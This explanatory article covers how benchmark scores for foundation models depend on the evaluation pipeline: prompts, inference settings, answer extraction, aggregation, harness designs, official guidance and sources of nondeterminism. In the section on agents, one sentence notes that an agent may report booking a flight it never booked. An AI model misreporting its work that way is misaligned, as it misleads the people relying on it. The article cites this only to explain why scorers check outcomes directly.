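# Reproducible Evaluation Pipelines for Foundation Models

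## What an evaluation pipeline is

An evaluation pipeline is the procedure that scores an AI model on a set of test questions. Before a developer can report that a model scores 80% on a test, software has to add instructions to each question, send it to the model, extract the answer from the reply, grade it, and average the grades. Someone has to decide how each step works, and a different choice at any step can change the model's score.

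Most of the models in question are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that introduced the term, defines one as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given only a prompt in ordinary language, GPT-3 could do passably at many tasks nobody had explicitly trained it for. That breadth makes such models awkward to test. A spam filter does one job and has two possible outputs, so its error rate is fairly easy to define. But a language model takes in text and returns text, so a tester has to write the task out as text and then convert the model's output into a form that can be marked right or wrong.

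A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, together with a rule for scoring answers to them. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items with four answer options each. Terms vary between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for what others often call a benchmark, and notes that those others use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

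Few people run items by hand. Most use a harness, which is software that runs evaluation pipelines on many models and benchmarks. It supplies the prompts, collects the replies, grades them and averages the results. One popular harness is EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), describes it as an orchestration library, built to run any benchmark on any model without favoring particular benchmarks. Each benchmark in the library comes with default settings for how to run it, so a user who gets a score from a single command relies on many choices that somebody else made.

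### The five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, each working on what the one inside it produced. For a given benchmark, the score S of a model m is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out.

- D is the dataset. It determines which items the model faces and which answers count as correct.
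- P is the prompt specification: the instructions around each item, any worked examples, the answer format the prompt asks for, and the chat formatting that tells the model where the user's words begin and end.
- I is inference, the step at which the model produces a reply. Here the evaluator chooses how much randomness goes into the wording, how long a reply may run, which characters cut it off, and what software and hardware serve the model.
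- E is extraction and scoring. Extraction finds the answer inside the reply. The scorer then grades it, by comparing strings, by running tests on code, or by asking another language model, which in that role is an LLM judge.
- A is aggregation, the rule that combines the grades of single items into one figure for the benchmark.

For the stages from P to A, Berriche and colleagues list nine settings that an evaluator has to fix, including the prompt template, the maximum reply length and the extraction rule. Whoever built or ran the test decides everything in the formula except the model, so Berriche and colleagues treat a score as the output of the whole pipeline, not as a property of the model alone. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, a single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*,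 similarly describe the pipeline as a measuring instrument and the dataset as only one part of it.

Because of the order of the nesting, anyone who has kept the model's replies can change E or A and recompute the score without querying the model again, so they can measure the effect of the change exactly. Changing P or I requires querying the model again for new replies. Berriche and colleagues call these two operations re-scoring and re-generation. Re-scoring requires the instance-level record (the stored prompt, output and grade for each item), because nobody can recover the replies from an average.

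A model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, although writing I as a function implies a single reply for each model and prompt. S(m) is therefore better thought of as one draw from a range of possible scores. Because of this variation, evaluators often run several trials per item, where a trial is one attempt by a model at an item.

### One item from start to finish

An invented test item might read, "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth". The dataset lists B as the correct answer because a person entered it. If they had entered A by mistake, the pipeline would penalise models that answered correctly, even if every later stage worked perfectly.

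At stage P, the harness pastes the item into a template. Even for a well-known benchmark, templates can differ while the questions and options stay the same, as Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* shows for GPQA-Diamond. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals library tells the model to think step by step and end with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. The one in OpenAI's gpt-oss repository asks only for a final answer as one of the four letters. Suppose the template for the planet item asks the model to answer directly with the option letter.

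Stage I sends the prompt. One of its settings, temperature, controls how much chance affects the choice of each word; the default ranged from 0 to 1 across the four libraries that Epoch AI compared. The model replies, "The answer is (B), because Mercury has the smallest orbit." Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a length limit of three tokens would probably have ended the reply at "The answer is", leaving no B for later stages to recover.

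Stage E must then extract an answer from that sentence. If the extraction rule searches for a letter in brackets, it finds B, which the scorer matches to the stored answer, and the item scores 1. A rule that expects the whole reply to be a bare letter finds nothing in the sentence, so the item gets no credit, even though the model, prompt and reply are the same.

Looser rules can also score replies incorrectly. Some pipelines check only whether the reply begins with the correct letter, which would accept "B, because Mercury has the smallest orbit" but reject the reply above. Others take the first option letter that stands alone anywhere in the text. That works here, but in "A small orbit means a short year, so the answer is (B)" it would mistake the article "A" for the answer, Venus. It would also mark a wrong answer correct if the stray letter happened to match the right option.

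The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. If another program will use the model's answers, a reply in the wrong format is a failure, so the strict rule is appropriate. If the purpose is to find out whether the model knows the planets, the strict rule also tests whether it can follow the format. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model did not know the answer or did not follow the format.

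This reflects a more general difficulty, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty because a mechanical check is enough for four permitted answers, as long as the model keeps to the expected form. An LLM judge could easily identify the B in the sentence above, but it adds its own errors to the score.

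Evaluators can also use likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no reply, so there is no answer to extract. For each of the four options, the harness computes log P(a | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to option a after prompt x. It takes the option with the highest value as the model's answer. El Filali and Bedar say this method needs little compute and is easy to reproduce, but they warn that it may inflate the scores of models that happen to suit the benchmark's answer format. It also cannot be used with many commercial models, because their providers do not expose the probabilities.

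Finally, stage A combines the grade for the planet item with the other grades. When a benchmark covers several subjects, even a plain average can be taken over all items or over the subject scores. If a model gets 80% of 90 physics items right and 40% of 10 astronomy items, averaging over all items gives 76%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 60%. The same choice arises with MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that it shifts MMLU results by several percentage points.

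### Unreadable answers and the denominator

The evaluator must also decide how to score replies that the strict rule cannot read. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, while the extraction rule cannot read the other 20 replies. If unreadable replies count as wrong, the score is 60%. If the evaluator drops them, the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Both calculations are correct, and a results table could report either number as "accuracy".

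The choice of rule can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model gives 100 readable replies, 70 right and 30 wrong, so that it scores 70% under either rule. It beats the first model by ten points if unreadable replies count as wrong and loses to it by five if they do not.

If an evaluator drops unreadable replies, a model that gives one correct answer and 99 pieces of gibberish scores 100%. Berriche and colleagues therefore keep such replies in the denominator, count them as wrong and report their share separately, which seems the better default. Some results, though, are missing through no fault of the model, because a server may time out or the service that hosts the LLM judge may fail. The harness that Berriche and colleagues built leaves judge failures out of the calculation, and Epoch AI, except in pathological cases, makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes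 a score on its benchmarking hub. Replies cut short by the evaluator's own length limit are harder to classify, because they look like model failures in the data but result from a setting at stage I.

### When the model is an agent

Many newer benchmarks ask for a job instead of an answer: fix this bug, book this flight. The model then works as an agent, which means that it calls tools, looks at the results and decides on the next step, over and over. The software that makes this possible is the scaffold. It supplies the tools, the memory and the loop, and it usually brings prompts and sampling settings of its own, so in terms of the formula it occupies parts of both P and I. Anthropic draws the consequence that a test of "an agent" is a test of the scaffold and the model together. (Anthropic's other name for a scaffold is "agent harness", which invites confusion with the evaluation harness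 that runs the test.)

The scorer changes too. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so a well-built scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Results from repeated trials can also be aggregated in different ways. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task three times out of four and gets three independent trials. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k (here with k = 3), is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, called pass^k, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k may be the relevant measure for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but an airline's customers would care whether the agent succeeds every time, which pass^k measures.

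### Five questions about a score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on these issues for public comment in early 2026. The notice announcing it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. In the meantime, readers can ask five questions about a benchmark score.

1. Can someone obtain it again? A score is reproducible if another run under the same protocol, the written set of choices that fixes how one evaluation is run, gives the same result or very nearly.
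2. Can it be set beside another score? A gap between two models tells a reader something about the models only if a difference between their pipelines does not account for it.
3. How uncertain is it? A benchmark has a limited number of items and a model's replies vary, so every average comes with a margin of error.
4. Does it measure what it claims to? The ability that an evaluation sets out to measure is its construct, and a perfectly repeatable score can still miss it.
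5. Had the model met the answers before? If information about them reached the model by some route other than the ability under test, which is known as contamination, the score may overstate that ability.

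## How frameworks specify criteria, tasks and methods

None of these five questions can be answered until someone writes down what an evaluation is meant to do and how. An evaluation framework provides that specification. Software developers use "framework" to mean a harness, where the specification consists of code and configuration files. Standards bodies also use the term for guidance documents, which set out the decisions an evaluator has to make and their order.

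Suppose a bank is considering a model to answer customers' questions about fees. The bank first needs criteria. It might require only that answers be correct, or also that they not promise refunds the bank won't pay. It needs tasks, which could be exam questions on banking or real emails from last year. And it needs a method for running the model, grading the replies and combining the grades.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) catalogues the elements of such specifications, based on an analysis of many existing evaluations. This descriptive catalogue keeps the field's existing terms, and an evaluation need not contain every element. Harness developers have to be more prescriptive, because software needs a default for every setting.

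### Three software designs

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), introduced at Stanford University in 2022, evaluates models on a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario is a use of a language model, such as answering questions or summarising news. The metrics include accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness and toxicity. The grid can show that a model is both accurate and prone to toxic output, which accuracy scores alone would not reveal. The drawback is that HELM's designers decide which scenarios and metrics matter. Biderman and colleagues class HELM with the libraries that prescribe benchmarks, unlike their own lm-eval.

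The basic unit of lm-eval is the task, usually a short configuration file. The file specifies the data source, the prompt format, the type of output to request from the model, and the rules for processing that output and computing the metrics. A user can change the prompt by editing one line. The file and the library's version number together specify the evaluation, so readers can find the settings when a paper cites both. According to Biderman and colleagues, citing them has become a de facto reporting standard.

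To choose defaults, the developers of lm-eval first look for a procedure that people who train language models widely agree on. Failing that, they use a clear official implementation, then a procedure that evaluators widely agree on, and finally whichever common implementation they prefer. They put trainers first partly because trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and partly because outsiders often cannot run a company's model in the form its report describes, so they have to copy the company's setup to get comparable numbers. This is a sensible way to stay close to published scores, but it gives the companies being tested the first say over the test conditions, and Biderman and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as advertisements.

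Tasks in lm-eval send three kinds of request to a model. A likelihood request measures the probability the model assigns to a given text after a given prompt. A rolling likelihood request does the same for a whole document, to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. A generation request has the model write until it reaches a stopping condition. A model can run a task only if it supports the kind of request the task uses. The project's description, EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, lists the OpenAI and Anthropic chat interfaces as supporting only generation, because they do not return the necessary probabilities. Models that run on the evaluator's own machines can generally handle all three.

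The library is still growing. As of December 2025, EleutherAI's description listed over 60 standard benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,986 benchmarks in version 0.4.12, presumably because it counts subtasks separately.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, builds a task from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver is everything between the dataset item and the final reply. It may be a single call to the model, a sequence in which the model drafts an answer, criticises it and tries again, or a complete agent with tools. In the formula S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))), the solver covers P and I, and the scorer covers E. An evaluator can therefore replace a plain prompt with an agent without changing the dataset or scorer, which is useful for measuring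 how much the agent's tools help.

Inspect also keeps full logs of each run, so runs can be re-scored. In a July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites Inspect and Moonshot, a tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, as examples of software that supports modular evaluations. Both come with many public benchmarks installed.

### The Key Problem and the choice of scorer

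Someone has to supply a scorer for any harness, and the scorer has to deal with the Key Problem of recognising when two answers mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues sort approaches to this problem into three groups. An evaluator can restrict the possible answers until a mechanical check is enough, use an automatic grader that approximates a judgement of meaning, or pay people to grade the answers.

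Multiple choice is the most common restriction. It makes grading easy and leaves little room for dispute, but the model has to recognise an answer instead of producing one, and with four options it can get about 25% by guessing. It also differs from the bank's real use, where customers would ask questions without supplying possible answers. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood disagreed with those in which the model wrote its answer. A milder restriction is structured generation, where the software prevents the model from writing anything outside a set format. The model still has to come up with the content, but the format fixes where the extraction rule looks for it.

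For some tasks, the evaluator can test an answer by running it. If the item asks for a program that sorts a list, the scorer runs the program on several lists and checks the output. Any program that sorts them correctly passes, however it is written. But Biderman and colleagues describe such checks as practical only in rare cases, and tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Running code written by a model can also be dangerous. For such tasks, lm-eval has an option to save the replies without running or grading them, so that the evaluator can do both elsewhere.

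Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, count the short runs of words that a reply shares with a reference answer. They need little computation, and in theory anyone can reproduce their scores exactly. If the reference is "The drug is safe for children", the reply "The drug is not safe for children" contains all six of its words, and "Kids can take it" contains none. A metric based on overlap would score the first reply higher, even though it means the opposite of the reference.

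An LLM judge would have little trouble with that pair, but it is the same kind of system as the model it grades and may make the same mistakes. Evaluators therefore have to check its grades against human ones. Human grading is slow and expensive, and Biderman and colleagues note that it can also be flawed, especially on complex questions such as whether a text is factually correct.

If a good executable test exists, it is probably the best of these options, since it checks what the answer does and requires no judgement about language. Most of what people ask of language models has no such test. The International Network warns that automating grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score over the ones an evaluator cares about. Over time, this could distort what the field measures. The Network advises evaluators to treat automation as a separate design decision and justify it against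 the purpose of the evaluation.

### Scoring an option by its likelihood

Likelihood scoring leaves no reply to interpret, but its calculation contains a choice that can change which option counts as the model's answer.

Let x be the prompt and let a be an answer option made up of m tokens, a₁ to aₘ. The log-likelihood of the option is the sum

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

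Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one token of the option, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. To compute the sum, the harness appends the option to the prompt and runs the model once on the combined text. The model returns probabilities for every position, and the harness adds the logarithms of those for the option's own tokens. It then selects the option with the highest total.

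A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0. Every extra token can therefore only lower the total or leave it unchanged, and the rule tends to favour short options. One remedy is to divide by length and compare averages:

log P(a | x) / m

A question might have two options, where option 1 has a total log-likelihood of −4.0 over 2 tokens and option 2 has −5.0 over 5 tokens. Option 1 has the higher total, but option 2 has the higher average per token, at −1.0 compared with −2.0. If option 2 is correct, ranking the options by total gives the item a score of 0 and ranking them by average gives it a score of 1, with the same model, prompt and probabilities.

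The two rules measure different things. With natural logarithms, the model gives all of option 1 a probability of about 1.8% and all of option 2 about 0.7%, so option 1 is the likelier continuation. But a typical token has a probability of about 37% in option 2 and about 14% in option 1, so option 2 is less surprising for its length. Averaging can also overcorrect for length. Once the model has seen the first tokens of a long name, the last ones are almost certain, and they raise the average while giving little evidence of whether the name is the right answer.

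Dividing by tokens has another drawback, because an option that is 2 tokens for one model may be 4 for another. The rule would treat the two models differently for reasons unrelated to the question. So lm-eval offers a version that divides by the option's length in bytes, which depends only on the text, and reports the result as "acc_norm" next to the plain "acc". Biderman and colleagues also describe a less standard rule, based on mutual information, which subtracts the option's log-likelihood after an empty or neutral prompt such as "Answer:". This measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

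Suppose that option 1 is 14 bytes long and option 2 is 15, and that their log-likelihoods after the neutral prompt are −6.0 and −12.0. Two of the four rules then select option 1, and the other two select option 2.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −5.0 | Option 1 |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | Option 2 |
| Average per byte | −0.29 | −0.33 | Option 1 |
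| Gain over neutral prompt | +2.0 | +7.0 | Option 2 |

No general argument shows which rule is right. GPT-3's developers used the raw sum for some tasks and the average per token for others. A specification therefore has to name the rule, ideally before the evaluator sees the results, because trying several rules and reporting the best result tends to overstate the score.

Evaluators can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt with letters and scoring only the letters. A single letter is normally one token, so no length correction is needed. However, the model must understand the lettered format, and older models often did not. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues got 72.4% from the open model GPT-NeoX-20B by scoring the text of the answers and 26.5%, which is close to guessing, by scoring letters. Mixtral-8x7B, a later model, did better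 with letters on the harder ARC-Challenge set, getting 81.3% compared with 56.7% for answer text. Biderman and colleagues write that if letters had been the standard format from the start, they might have concluded that the training data behind GPT-NeoX was worthless.

Frameworks also need a rule for the boundary between prompt and option. A model's tokenizer may split the text differently when the two are joined than when they are separate, and a space at the end of the prompt can be enough to cause this. lm-eval moves such spaces to the start of the option, which its developers say removes most of the problem.

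### The order of decisions in official guidance

A harness can run any of these rules, but the bank still has to decide whether multiple-choice questions about fees are worth running. Official guidance starts with that decision. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, and a glossary follows. NIST took comments until March 31, and the International Network's guide still linked to the initial draft in July.

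The order matters because an evaluator who starts from the available benchmarks will usually end up measuring whatever those benchmarks cover. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to use a model to answer customers' emails. If it starts from a popular finance exam, it will learn how the model does on finance exams, but if it starts from the decision, it may find that no public benchmark resembles those emails.

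The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and adapts it for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build). The UK's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), announced it as the Network's first best-practice guidance. The guide starts with the reason for the evaluation, followed by a precise definition of the construct, including what it leaves out. If the construct has several components, the evaluator should measure them separately or keep them from confounding one another. For example, a fee assistant might need both arithmetic and knowledge of the bank's rules, and a single score could not show which had failed.

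The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks only after this. Under the guide, the evaluator records what each candidate is claimed to measure and whether it measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome of interest. The evaluator should read some of the items where possible. Difficulty also matters, because a benchmark can't distinguish between strong models if they all score near the top. A baseline, such as the score of human experts, helps readers judge whether a score of 10% is good or poor.

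After selection, the evaluator writes the protocol. The guide names three aims for it that can conflict: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. The evaluator then conducts elicitation experiments and writes, runs and debugs the code. The guide recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger validation runs before the full evaluation, so that the evaluator finds a broken extraction rule before spending the whole budget. EleutherAI similarly suggests that lm-eval users testing closed chat models first inspect the output from about ten items.

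The guide has a narrower scope than the NIST draft. It assumes evaluators use existing evaluations and doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret results. It also excludes several kinds of testing, including adversarial attacks on a model's safeguards and human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task compared with, for example, an internet search. NIST has since addressed uplift separately. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22, 2027.

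In August, NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that need an assessment of their own. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the framework is meant for any kind of AI system, including simple statistical models. Organisations use it to produce a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools that yield data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts they want to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The bank would state what it needs to know, choose and build measurements for it, run them, and then ask what the results justify.

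Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests because completing a checklist can become a goal in itself. An organisation may then show that it did an assessment without knowing whether it assessed the right risk. The concern is fair, but if two banks each build an assessment around their own objectives, their results will probably not be comparable. A regulator who wanted to compare them would need some of the standardisation that Marks warns against.

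### Models that take images, sound and video

Many foundation models now accept images, audio and video as well as text, and evaluators have separate toolkits for these, each with its own prompts, software requirements and scoring code. EleutherAI, for instance, describes image support in lm-eval as a prototype and refers users to a separate project, lmms-eval, for broader multimodal support. Lee and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean company NAVER, observe that developers faced with these separate toolkits often leave the more awkward kinds of input untested.

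OmniEvaluator, a system by Lee and colleagues, connects existing tools without rewriting their benchmarks. It links four ways of running a model to four evaluation libraries, including lm-eval and lmms-eval. Lee and colleagues define a common record format and write one adapter for each tool. This takes 4 + 4 = 8 adapters, whereas connecting every pair directly would take 4 × 4 = 16 pieces of software. Adding a tool takes one more adapter.

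A record holds the item, the model's raw reply, the processed reply and the score. In one example, the item is a video sampled at 64 evenly spaced frames, with a question about what happened. The raw reply is "A. Ate the medicine.", the processed reply is "A", and the score is 1. Records for audio items list a sampling rate instead of frame settings. Each run also saves its prompt template, generation settings, model revision, benchmark version and metric settings with the outputs. A user can load this bundle to repeat the run.

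Putting several libraries behind one interface also makes it easy to see where their results differ. Lee and colleagues tested the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about what an image contains. With the prompt lmms-eval provides for POPE, the model scored 88.4. With a general prompt that did not prescribe an answer format, it scored 0.0 because its replies no longer had the form the scoring code required. A second library, VLMEvalKit, gave 87.6 and 86.4 for the same two kinds of prompt. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the libraries gave 80.5 and 25.2 even with their own recommended prompts.

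Lee and colleagues trained a small LLM judge, which they call a verifier, to find out whether the answers themselves had changed. It reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. On POPE it gave the two sets of lmms-eval replies 88.4 and 87.1, so nearly all of the collapse came from the scoring rule. On MMStar, another image benchmark, the model's lmms-eval score fell from 62.7 to 47.9 when the prompt changed, and its verifier score fell from 61.5 to 48.0, so the new prompt seems to have made the answers worse. Comparing the lmms-eval and verifier scores helps separate a failure of extraction from a change in the model's performance.

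The verifier is still subject to the Key Problem. On 1,566 replies that people had checked, with disputed cases given priority, it agreed with the human verdict 85.0% of the time. Two much larger commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed about 90% of the time. The results on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, are more worrying. The benchmark's own scorer, which runs the code, gave three models 54.2, 53.4 and 50.4. The verifier, which only reads the code, gave them 76.2, 83.6 and 86.5, reversing their order. The differences under the original scorer are small, and some programs may have failed because of formatting. Still, a verifier that passes 86.5% of one model's programs when the tests pass 50.4% is hard to trust on code. Lee and colleagues recommend the verifier as a supplement and keep each benchmark's own metric as the reference when evaluators use it as intended.

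OmniEvaluator also inherits any bugs in the libraries it connects, although running a benchmark through two of the libraries can expose them. It handles only models that reply in text, whereas many foundation models in medical imaging return a list of numbers that summarises a scan. To test such a model, an evaluator typically trains a small classifier on those numbers and checks whether the classifier can, for instance, tell tumours from healthy tissue. The specification then has to cover the classifier and its training data as well as the foundation model. EvalBlocks, published in January 2026, is a modular pipeline for evaluating foundation models in medical imaging.

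## Reproducibility: getting the same result again

Two teams can follow the same specification and still get different scores. Whether that is a problem depends on what the second team kept the same. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup. It is reproducible if another team gets it with the first team's materials, such as its code, data and settings. It is replicable if a study with new materials reaches the same conclusion.

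A lab could check the repeatability of its GPQA-Diamond score by running its own script twice. An outside group could check reproducibility by downloading and running the lab's script. It could check replicability by writing new graduate-level science questions and its own code, and seeing whether the same model still scored highest.

Other texts may use these words differently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting them from new data. It cites a review that found some fields use the two words interchangeably and others give them opposite meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020)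 swapped ACM's definitions of the two words to match wider scientific usage, so a "Results Reproduced" badge on a 2019 paper means what "Results Replicated" means today.

### Same outputs, same score or same ranking

Two runs can agree in the models' outputs, in their scores or in their ranking. With the same scorer, identical outputs guarantee identical scores, and identical scores guarantee an identical ranking. But the same ranking can come from different scores, and the same scores from different outputs.

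A model might get 70 of 100 items right in each of two runs but produce different outputs, with four items going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Two models might score 70% and 71% in one run and 71% and 70% in the next, which reverses their ranking although each score moves by only one point. If a software update lowers every model's score by five points, all the scores change but the ranking stays the same.

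How closely a repeated run should match the original depends on its purpose. A programmer debugging a harness wants identical outputs, so that any difference between two runs must come from the change in the code. A company choosing between two models mainly needs the ranking to hold. For a published score, agreement within a margin of error is usually enough, and the width of that margin depends partly on the number of trials. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), results should similarly agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and any differences should be too small to change a paper's main claims.

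### Reproducible and worthless

A scorer with a bug might ignore the answer key and mark "B" correct on every item. A model that answers B on 27 of 100 items would then score 27%, and a program that prints "B" for every item would score 100%. If the model's outputs never change, anyone who runs the code will get the same 27%. The outputs, scores and rankings are all reproducible, but the scores show only how often each model answers B.

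The National Academies illustrate this problem with an archery target that has three arrows close together in an outer ring. The shots are precise but not accurate, and more shots like them would not reveal where the centre is. Rerunning the faulty scorer would not reveal its bug either, but a replication with an independently written scorer probably would, as would reading a few graded answers.

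Something similar happened with SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited. Its script limits replies to five tokens, but the Azure service they used to run GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16. Every request failed, and the script searched the error messages for answer letters. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, entirely from accidental matches. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. The error would recur each time someone ran the original script on that service.

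A score of 0.3% looks wrong, but other bugs produce plausible scores. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe a loader for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The loader always lists the correct options first, so a scorer that tends to favour early options will give inflated results. They also warn that a naive loader for CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, can treat the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer.

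LLM judges can introduce a similar error. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined 131 configuration files in OpenCompass, an evaluation library, that use a language model as a grader. In 27 of them, the judge sees a multiple-choice question with lettered options and must reply A if the candidate's answer is correct and B if it is not. If the judge answers the question instead of grading the candidate's answer, the software reads its letter as a verdict. In an experiment with 500 pairs of questions and candidate answers, the judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the correct option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, but only once when the correct option was moved to C or D.

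### Why a model at temperature zero can answer differently

Identical outputs are hard to get even from a pipeline without bugs. At temperature zero, the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token rather than sampling one at random. The same prompt can still produce different replies because computers round numbers.

Models do their arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. So

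(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

A model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order can affect the reply. The cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work at the same time and may finish in any sequence, but the calculations that produce a reply normally do not depend on which core finishes first. For example, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the cores' finishing order, which many people blame when replies differ, is not the main cause.

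The order of addition changes because of batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software chooses a way of adding that suits the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and then add the partial sums. This changes the rounding, so a user who sends the same prompt at a busy time and a quiet time can get slightly different probabilities. Servers that run on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

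Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question that diverged at such a point. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the reply can change too.

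To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

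The lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. One of these parts is attention, the operation through which a model uses the earlier tokens in a text. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four chunks of 250 in one batch and into a different number of chunks in another. The new version fixes the chunk size, so 1,000 tokens always become three chunks of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

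Deterministic software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

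Evaluators no longer have to build this themselves. vLLM, the inference engine (software that runs a model and returns its replies) that the lab modified, now has a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents this mode for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the SGLang engine. The LLM-42 project checks tokens after the model produces them and redoes those that fail. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism, so a server could guarantee identical outputs for evaluations without slowing down all its other users.

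### From different words to different scores

An answer's wording can change without changing its grade. For example, a scorer checking Feynman's birthplace should accept both "Queens, New York" and "New York City". To find out how often scores change too, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They tested all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes.

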